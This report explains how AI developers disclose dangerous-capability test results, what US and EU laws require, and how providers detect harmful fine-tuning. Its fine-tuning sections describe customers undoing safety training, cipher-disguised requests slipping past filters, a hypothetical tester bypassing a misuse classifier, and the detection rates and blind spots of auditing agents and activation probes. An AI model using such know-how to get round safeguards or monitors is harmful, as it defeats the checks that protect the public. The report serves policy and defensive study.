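Honest developers need scrutiny too, because the tests are hard to interpret. In its system card for o3, OpenAI reported that the model scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. The older o1 had also scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better. But OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

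Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version had simply stopped registering improvement. They could work this out because OpenAI had stated which version it used. Google's system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder to interpret, because it compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On one test the experts had taken a harder version, so the comparison somewhat flatters the model.)

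Published results also give defenders time to prepare. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could respond to such a finding by checking their customers more carefully. This kind of warning is even more useful before an open-weight release.

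### What publication can give away

A good test of a dangerous skill has to resemble the dangerous task. To learn whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, testers identify the steps where novices usually fail and ask the model how to get past them. A complete report would list those steps, the best answers, and the prompts and tools that produced them, and it would show attackers which model to use. Publishing it would therefore create an information hazard, which gets worse as the test improves.

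A report can do harm without containing any instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, warns in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* of "attention hazards", which arise when a report makes people aware of a kind of misuse they might not have considered. For example, if a developer reported in a system card that a model was unusually good at one obscure method of attack, someone might adopt that method without ever using the model.

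Publishing the questions can also spoil the test. Developers train models partly on text from the internet, which may include the questions and their answers, so a later model may score well from memory. Overstating a model's capabilities is safer than understating them, but a developer that suspects a leak has an excuse to dismiss a real warning and needs specialists to write and check a replacement test.

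Supporters of withholding can add that a developer who withholds a detail can still release it later, whereas publication is irreversible. Supporters of publishing usually reply that malicious users will learn what a model is good at by trying it. This reply is fairly persuasive for a model that anybody can use freely, but much less so when a misuse classifier blocks most attempts, only vetted organisations have access, or the developer hasn't released the model.

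### Secrets that protect the company

Developers also withhold information because competitors could use it. This may include their training data or the software they built to get the best performance from a model. A reader can distinguish this motive from safety by asking who would gain from the missing detail, though some details would help both attackers and competitors. The Forum, for instance, wants developers to keep private the data that improved a model's score on a biology test, partly because of misuse and partly because of "proprietary concerns".

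Neither security nor trade secrecy justifies hiding the detail from everyone, since an official or an outside expert can read it in confidence. These reasons also weaken at different times. A description of a security flaw becomes safer to publish once the developer has fixed the flaw, while a trade secret loses its value when competitors catch up.

Many omissions from system cards don't fit either reason well. The number of questions in a test, the graders' qualifications and the average score of human experts would seldom help an attacker or a competitor. Reed and colleagues think developers could fill some of these gaps just by summarising a few details from the paper that introduced the test. It seems more likely that such gaps result from haste or reluctance to invite criticism than from caution.

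### The Forum's three tiers

The Forum based its reporting tiers for biology tests on discussions with experts, and the tiers reflect the preliminary thinking of its member companies. By default, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Everyone | The research question, the general method, the models tested, a redacted example question, headline results and the study's limitations |
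| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods and results, and how testers enhanced the model |
| Private disclosure | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, security agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test questions |

A threat model, in this sense, is a description of who might cause the harm, how, and where the AI would help them.

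The access tier for a piece of information can depend on the test result. For example, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but not if the test found an exploitable flaw in that model that could significantly increase biological risks. Information about a specific flaw can be shared more widely after the developer patches it, or after a fixed period such as 12 months.

Some of the experts wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability. Such a claim supports a decision to release the model with lighter safeguards, so outsiders have more reason to check it. Publishing the results is also safer, because an attacker can learn little from a test that the model failed. When a model crosses a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk, so the public gets the least detail about the most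 dangerous models. This is hard to avoid if the hazard is real, but it makes the choice of trusted readers very important. The Forum doesn't explain how anyone qualifies as trusted.

The experts also disagreed about whether developers should publish model enhancements, the extra training or software that testers use to find out how much a model can do. Many thought they should. The Forum found too little agreement to recommend this and suggests publishing only general facts, such as how many hours the testers spent.

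### The STREAM standard

STREAM approaches the problem from the reader's side. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies about what an outsider needs to know in order to interpret a chemical or biological test. The result was a checklist of 28 criteria in six groups:

- what threat the test relates to, and what score would show that the model has or lacks the ability;
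- how many questions the test contains, and how people or software graded the answers;
- which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, and how they tried to get its best performance;
- the scores, with their uncertainty;
- how human experts did, or some other point of comparison;
- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would change its mind.

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. If 23 criteria apply and a report satisfies ten, partly satisfies eight and misses five, it scores 14. The score doesn't measure whether the model is safe. A developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test, because readers could then see that the test was bad.

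STREAM lets developers leave hazardous details out of a system card without losing marks if they give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the card includes that body's statement about them. Developers can also black out major parts of the example question, provided that readers can still see how difficult the question is.

Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from spring 2025, before the standard existed. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card included some or all of the information. No single test was documented nearly that fully, and the best-documented test in the Gemini card met or partly met only 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it.

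None of the cards met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or specified what would prove the developer's conclusions wrong. The Forum's tiers reserve details of testers' methods for trusted networks, which might explain why the cards didn't describe them fully. But the Forum also wants developers to publish an example question with the hazardous parts removed, so the tiers can't explain why the cards had none. Anthropic's card, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons so generally that readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Publishing one redacted question would have shown them which it was, while keeping the other 32 secret.

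### One biology test for three audiences

Suppose that the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier, wants to know whether it could coach a novice through difficult laboratory work. The developer gives Heron 60 written questions about why an experiment failed. For the public, it writes:

> We tested whether Heron can troubleshoot failed virology experiments, a skill that novices usually lack. With its safeguards switched off, Heron answered 33 of 60 questions correctly (55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 68%). Eight biologists with doctorates averaged 40%. We had decided in advance that only a score below 30% would rule out a dangerous level of skill. We therefore can't rule it out, and we are releasing Heron with a strict misuse classifier. An example question is "A culture of [removed] stopped growing after [removed]. What probably went wrong, and how would you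 check?" A government institute has read the full results and agrees with our conclusion.

A journalist can use this to check that the developer applied its own threshold. A statistician can see that 30% lies well outside the interval, so the developer was right not to rule the skill out. The statistician can also see that eight experts are too few to show convincingly that Heron is better than a typical biologist. Neither reader learns which kinds of experiment Heron scores highest on.

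Trusted researchers and other developers receive an additional page, which names the topics that appear here as letters:

> Heron answered 19 of 20 questions on topic A, 10 of 20 on topic B and 4 of 20 on topic C. It could search the scientific literature, and it chose its best answer from five attempts at each question. The attached threat model sets out where we think a novice would need help.

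The breakdown would help an attacker, who would learn to rely on Heron for topic A and look elsewhere for topic C. A test designer would learn that topic A is nearly at its ceiling, which isn't visible in the overall score of 55%. Even a much better model could gain only one more point there, so the developer needs harder questions before it tests Heron's successor.

The last page goes only to the evaluators and a security agency:

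> One tester got hazardous answers from Heron with every safeguard switched on. We attach a log of how the tester did this, along with all 60 questions and their answers. We expect to fix the flaw within three weeks.

These readers can confirm the fix and repeat the test. The page also shows a problem with the public version, which cites the classifier to reassure the public even though the developer knows a way around it. Publishing the method would be reckless, but the developer could delay the release for three weeks or tell the public that it is still correcting a weakness in the safeguards. It could describe the flaw to everyone after the fix or after a set period.

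### What the law requires

Developers are no longer entirely free to choose between these versions. *California SB 53* (2025) found that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across the industry and made some reporting compulsory. A California Assembly committee analysis calls the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the year before. New York amended its RAISE Act along similar lines in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

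| Rules | What the developer must publish | What goes only to officials | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Summaries of its framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full model report; incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
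| California SB 53 | Its framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as in California | The same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
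| Illinois SB 315 | Its framework; transparency reports that summarise risk assessments; audit results | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | 72 hours | Set separately for first and later violations |

The European rules give officials more access to evaluation results than the public. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the code gives the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report contains all relevant test results, an explanation of how the testers scored them and tried to get the model's best performance, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Only national security law can justify redactions in the AI Office's copy. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long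 as it sends an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

The developer must then send updates within five business days of confirming them, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. The public gets a summary, but the developer may leave out anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. For Heron, the AI Office would see more than the trusted researchers did, and the public might see less than in the example above.

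The code gives a developer two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

California relies more on publication. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish their safety frameworks. By the time they deploy a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. Deployment includes giving a model to any third party to use, so a release to 50 vetted companies would seem to trigger the reporting duty just as a public launch would, unless those companies were mainly helping to develop or evaluate the model.

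SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed the summaries must be, and it encourages but doesn't require good reporting practice. A few sentences about Heron might be enough. But the law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so Heron's developer could violate it by praising the classifier without disclosing the known way around it.

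A developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The law therefore pushes developers to separate commercial reasons for redaction from safety reasons. But it doesn't require them to send the unredacted report to the state, so officials may never read what they removed. A statement from an independent body, of the kind STREAM recommends, would help fill that gap.

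California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that developers use internally. Both these summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

New York's duties and grounds for redaction are almost identical, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), but reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The penalties in the table come from the governor's press release, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports. An earlier text set them ten times higher.

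Illinois's frontier AI law borrows many of its core duties from California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains that incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Although the law takes effect in 2027, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to have a framework and undergo audits begin only in 2028.

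The American penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. A European company with turnover of €500 million could face a fine of €15 million. Publicity from a state attorney general's lawsuit may deter companies of this size more than the fine does.

All four sets of rules tie the public report to the release of a model, so a developer generally has no duty under them to publish an alarming finding about an unreleased model. In California and New York, the finding might appear in a confidential summary if it bore on the risks of internal use. It probably wouldn't count as a "critical safety incident", because that definition mostly requires actual injury or damage, or a model that deceives its developer.

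### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about such a finding (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. The companies reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

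Anthropic and OpenAI publicly advised organisations to move quickly to the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. These standards were designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics, which the newly found weaknesses don't affect. Both companies brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the vulnerable algorithms.

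The companies also wrote that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) took this as a strong sign that "a cryptography apocalypse is not imminent" (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*).

Attackers learn from even this short statement that the weaknesses exist, that AI models can find them, and that there is no need to search the post-quantum standards. The companies evidently judged that defenders would gain more. They pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and a foreign lab that found the same weaknesses might tell nobody.

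Defenders can replace old cryptography without knowing how the attack works, so the case for withholding the method is unusually strong here. Withholding the names of the algorithms does more harm, because a hospital with 40 systems to convert and money for ten this year can't tell which ten are most exposed.

Withholding a result also prevents outsiders from checking it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other attacked a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains how other cryptographers can verify such work. For HAWK, Anthropic could share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys from a weakened version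 of the scheme. The AES attack was a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help verify it, but experts still have to confirm that the proof establishes the right claim. Only people briefed by the companies or the government can check the December findings in these ways.

### How this differs from disclosing a software flaw

Security researchers handle software flaws through an established routine called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days. The maker writes a patch and sends it to customers, and the finder then publishes the details. The Forum's proposal for flaws in AI models follows the same pattern, with release after a patch or a period such as 12 months.

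Anthropic and OpenAI followed the first part of this routine by reporting privately and withholding the details. But no single company can patch a weakness in the mathematics. Every organisation that relies on a vulnerable algorithm has to replace it, and will do so only if warned. The public warning therefore had to come before the fix, whereas someone who finds a software flaw can often wait until the patch is ready before telling the public.

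The US government also took on much of the role that the software's maker normally has. It can warn operators of critical systems and coordinate their response. Unlike a software maker, it has intelligence agencies that could exploit an unpublished weakness against foreign targets. On 2 December it publicly urged a faster move to the new standards, which reduces the value of any such advantage. Users in other countries still depend on the US government's judgement about what they may know.

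The companies gave no date for publishing their methods, which is the biggest difference from coordinated disclosure. There, the deadline puts pressure on the maker and assures everyone else that they will eventually see the evidence. A 90-day deadline would make little sense here, because many organisations will need years to change their systems. If the weaknesses affect encryption, early publication could also let someone who has recorded encrypted messages read them, even if the sender has since switched to a safer algorithm.

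The companies could still state their conditions for publishing, such as that most critical systems have been converted. Until then, they could prove that they have an attack by breaking a public test puzzle, but the choice of puzzle would reveal the algorithm. A safer option is to let independent cryptographers from several countries read the work in confidence and report whether it is correct. Governments that have received the details can also vouch for it, but users abroad might more readily believe cryptographers who aren't backed by an intelligence service.

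## Can providers detect harmful fine-tuning on their own services?

A provider that lets customers fine-tune a closed model needs to be able to detect when a customer is making the model dangerous. This would let hospitals and banks safely adapt even very capable models to their own work. Without that ability, the provider has to limit fine-tuning to customers it trusts or stop offering the service.

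*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that customers could cheaply undo much of a closed model's safety training through the provider's own service. It concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risk of closed models much closer to that of open ones. The closed model it tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is long out of date. Providers choose the customers, receive the data, run the training, hold the finished model and answer its users' requests, so whether the conclusion still holds depends on how well they use that control.

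### Checks before, during and after training

A provider can start by checking who the customer is. OpenAI launched GPT-4o fine-tuning for developers on every paid plan, according to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). A stricter provider could ask for the kind of proof that cyber defenders now supply to get their access. Identity checks are mainly useful because they make it harder for a customer who has been caught once to come back under another name. They don't reveal what a dataset will do to a model, and they don't help when an honest customer weakens the safeguards by accident.

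Providers can screen a dataset once the customer uploads it. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the data exceeds a severity level that customers can't change, the job fails. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories were responsible and doesn't charge for the job.

Screening fine-tuning data can miss harmful training and flag harmless text. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that screening examples one at a time is fundamentally limited as a defence against harmful fine-tuning. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) report that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 10.75% of a public dataset for training helpful assistants, including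 a reflection on why people fear death.

Customers may have no way to find out why a provider rejected their training file. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe. The customer had already run the file through OpenAI's public filter at a very sensitive setting, and the filter had flagged nothing.

Customers typically choose training settings such as the number of passes through the data (Youstra et al., 2025, *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*). The provider could restrict these choices or mix its own safety examples into the training data. Such measures may make an attack less effective, but they don't detect attempts. The bluntest restriction is to offer only older or weaker models for fine-tuning.

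The provider can test the model after training. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 test categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and instructions for illegal acts. OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its answers fail in any category. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the finished model and looks for the same four kinds of harm that it looks for in the training data. It records only whether the model can be deployed, which protects the customer's privacy but leaves little evidence of why a model passed.

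Neither list has a category for biological weapons or hacking, although OpenAI's category for illegal acts might cover some of both. The tests also measure what a model is willing to say. Checking whether a customer has made the model more skilled at something dangerous would require a dangerous capability evaluation, which is much more work than a routine check on each job.

The results can also be inconsistent. A customer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

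The last opportunity to detect harmful fine-tuning comes when people use the model. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. Monitoring can catch a model that passed every earlier check, but only after somebody has started to use it.

### An agent that audits the finished model

Egler and colleagues combined several of these checks in an auditing agent, an AI model that investigates a fine-tuning job and scores its risk from 0 to 10 before the customer can use the fine-tuned model. The agent can read the training data, get summaries of the whole dataset, run code, and ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions. It can also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, or tailor that test to what it has found in the data.

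The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make eight harmful models, using attacks from published research, and five harmless ones. The harmful models had evaded the service's existing defences. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, audited each model 20 times with every tool available. With the threshold set at a score of 9, it raised the alarm in 90 of the 160 audits of harmful models (56.2%) and in one of the 100 audits of harmless models. It detected each of the eight attacks at least once.

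Egler and colleagues also repeated the audits with fewer tools, for a total of more than 1,400. The table shows the share of audits of harmful fine-tuning that detected it, at three false-alarm rates.

| Tools available to the agent | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
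| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, tailored test and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test, which is roughly the kind of check providers already run on a finished model, caught fewer than one in five cases of harmful fine-tuning when used alone. Questioning the models without seeing the data was almost useless. The agent did much better when it could form a suspicion from the data and then test it on the model, which suggests that providers would catch much more by combining data screening with model testing.

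The 56.2% detection figure is not very reliable. At a 1% false-alarm rate, adding summaries to the tailored test cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then letting the agent run code raised it to 56.2%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, all three versions caught between 57% and 61%. The results probably vary so much at 1% because that limit allows only one false alarm in 100 audits, so two or three high scores for harmless models can raise the alarm threshold. One false alarm in 100 is also just about consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of 5%, and those 100 audits covered only five models.

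Some of the false alarms reflected real problems. A model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were neither helpful nor very coherent. The agent also gave high scores to a model trained on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information. A provider would want to know about the Kashmiri model, but closing the customer's account would be the wrong response, since the customer presumably meant no harm.

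Repeating the audit improved detection. In one version, ten agents audited each model, and a lead agent read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. Using only the data and the questions, this team caught 49.4% of the harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for one agent with the same tools. A single audit with these tools cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a lead agent would therefore probably add only a modest amount to the customer's bill.

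The choice of auditing model also matters. Given the data and the questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% at the 1% rate and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%. Egler and colleagues didn't use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. A provider that wants to audit with its best model may have to exempt that model from the safeguards, just as it exempts vetted customers.

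Egler and colleagues did not test the agent against attackers who know about it and design their data to fool it. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Some providers now also sell reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, so an auditor may have no example answers to read. The researchers write that attackers could still frequently evade the agent and that it needs more work before providers can rely on it in production.

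### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Youstra and colleagues instead used the numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes a request. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the numbers from one layer into a probability that the request is harmful. They trained it on several differently fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B at once so that it would learn signs of harm that survive fine-tuning. The probe adds very little computation and can run on every request.

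They tested the probe on one family of attacks, which disguise harmful requests so that a text filter won't recognise them. It detected over 99% on average across seven versions of the attack, with 100% on the four versions that had appeared in its training and 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% on the three that had not. It also classified at least 99.6% of requests correctly on each of the harmless fine-tunes.

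Other methods were less consistent. OpenAI's moderation filter detected at most 0.2% on any version. A Claude model instructed to look for disguised requests caught everything on five of the seven versions but only 45.8% on its worst. The fine-tuned model, when asked to judge the requests sent to it, caught at least 87% on every version, but a provider can't safely rely on a judge that the attacker has trained.

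The 99% for probes and the 56% for auditing agents are not directly comparable, because the tests were different. The agent had to judge a whole model before anyone used it, across eight quite different attacks, while the probe judged single requests that used variations on one attack. Every request in the probe's attack tests was harmful, so it could have scored well partly by recognising the disguise rather than the harm. That would still be useful to a provider, since few honest customers disguise their requests, but it is weaker evidence that the probe would catch other kinds of attack.

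When Youstra and colleagues trained the probe only on ordinary text, it did poorly on disguised requests. Adding a single kind of disguise to the training data improved it dramatically, so a provider may have to know roughly what sort of attack to expect. They also found that signs of harm were spread over at least 100 independent patterns in the model's activity, so any one probe could miss some of them. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the probe, and they left the kind of attack behind Davies and colleagues' finding for future work.

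A provider could use both methods, auditing each model once before release and then running a probe on its traffic. Egler and colleagues also suggest giving the auditing agent access to probes. Neither study measured how much the combination would catch.

### Turning a detection rate into a rule

Suppose Heron's developer sells fine-tuning to the public and receives 10,000 jobs a month, of which 20 are harmful. It uses an auditing agent that catches 56.2% of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each month, the agent will flag about 11 harmful jobs and 100 harmless ones, and miss about 9 harmful ones. Only about one in ten flagged jobs is harmful, so the developer can't simply ban everyone the agent flags. It needs reviewers for the roughly 111 flagged jobs a month, a way for customers to appeal, and a way to handle the harmful jobs the agent misses.

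Youstra and colleagues propose two alarm levels for their probe, and the same rule would suit an auditor. The provider automatically rejects a job or request that scores above the higher level, and asks for further review of one that scores between the two. The lower level can then be fairly sensitive, because a false alarm there delays the customer but doesn't close their account.

Customer checks make imperfect detection much more useful. An attacker has a 44% chance of getting one harmful job past the agent. If the developer closes the account after a confirmed alarm but the attacker can easily open another, the chance that at least one job gets through rises to 68% with two accounts and 82% with three. These figures assume the attempts are independent, and an attacker who finds a type of attack the agent handles badly would do better. If the developer verifies identity and the attacker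 can't come back, the chance stays near 44%.

How much a missed job matters depends on the model. The developer could first have its own staff retrain a version of Heron to be dangerous and measure its hacking ability, as it would before an open release. If even that version scored below the developer's threshold, the jobs the agent missed would do limited harm, and fine-tuning could be open to anyone. If it scored well above the threshold, 9 missed jobs out of 20 harmful ones would be far too many, and fine-tuning would belong in the vetted tier. On the published evidence, fine-tuning of the most capable models belongs in that tier.

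### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in three steps, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it stopped accepting them from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

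Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, which has already come, for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini.

OpenAI gave commercial and technical reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email telling developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. The company said that prompting had become "cheaper and faster" and that it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The passages Sawers quotes don't mention safety. One customer guessed in a forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, that the company wanted to save money.

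The stated reason is plausible. Sawers also quotes Rinat Abdullin, the founder of an AI consultancy, who thinks that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with giving a strong model better instructions and tools. Laurie Voss, of the AI company Arize, thinks a few specialised firms are training models more than ever while everyone else has stopped. A year earlier, OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses, comparing it to a tailored suit.

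The closure will reduce OpenAI's exposure to harmful fine-tuning, but some companies that still need a retrained model will use another provider or download open weights. The closure is also weak evidence about whether detection works, because OpenAI didn't present it as a response to detection failures.

### What other providers offer

Most developers have kept their best models out of their fine-tuning services. A November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, found that Anthropic's customers could fine-tune only Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon, which was older and smaller than its leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI had released GPT-5 but offered fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. Google, the exception, let customers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time.

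Google still sells fine-tuning of Gemini models. The newest model available for fine-tuning in June was Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to StreamingMeme's news summary *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). The title could suggest that 3.5 Pro was also available, but the text lists 2.5 Pro instead. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers open-weight models such as Llama 3.1.

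Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers its own Nova models and Claude 3 Haiku on its Bedrock platform. Bedrock supports reinforcement fine-tuning for Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B (AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*). In March, Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 more open-weight models on another platform, SageMaker AI, including the larger gpt-oss-120b and several smaller models distilled by DeepSeek (AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026)).

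| Provider | Models customers can fine-tune | Checks the provider or the survey describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, until 6 January 2027 | GPT-4.1 models, for active existing customers | Data screening, a test in 13 categories, monitoring in use |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, Llama, Phi, Mistral | Data screening and a test of the finished model for GPT models, in four categories |
| Google | Gemini models up to 3.5 Flash, open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 | Unspecified safety mitigations for Gemini; an optional evaluation after training |
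| Amazon | Nova, Claude 3 Haiku, and open-weight models including gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek | Unspecified safety mitigations for Claude 3 Haiku |

Microsoft lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 among the models its customers can fine-tune. A customer whom OpenAI turns away may therefore be able to fine-tune the same model elsewhere, so a rule about fine-tuning would have to cover every company that hosts the model.

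The checks are hard to compare. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes evaluation after training as optional, and a customer with bad intentions would leave it out. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Google and Anthropic had safety mitigations, but a regulator would need to know how many harmful jobs those mitigations stop and how many harmless ones they block. A provider could measure both by submitting known attacks and ordinary datasets to its own service, much as Egler and colleagues did with OpenAI's.

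Hosts of open-weight models have less reason to check carefully for harmful fine-tuning. Their customers can take the same weights to a less careful host or retrain them privately, so a strict host may lose business without preventing much harm. This argument is weaker for the largest open models, because someone who wants to remove their safeguards probably has to rent computers, and the rental company may be the last one able to notice.

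## Do safeguards survive fine-tuning once weights are public?

People who download a model's weights can run it without the misuse classifier. The filters and usage policies that protect closed models therefore give no reliable assurance for open-weight ones, as Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

Once weights are public, only the safeguards built into them remain, and fine-tuning can erode those too. People have already shared thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only try to make removing them laborious.

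A safeguard's strength therefore depends on how much data, computing power and skill it takes to remove. A safeguard that costs $100 to remove will discourage casual misuse but not much else. If removal cost as much as training a comparable model from scratch, the safeguard would be as strong as it needs to be, because an attacker with that much money could train their own model instead.

Refusal training is among the easier safeguards to remove by fine-tuning. Developers can make safeguards more durable by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. They can also use tamper-resistant training, which makes it harder to put the missing knowledge back.

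### Leaving dangerous material out

The best-known test of data filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some models on all the data and others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

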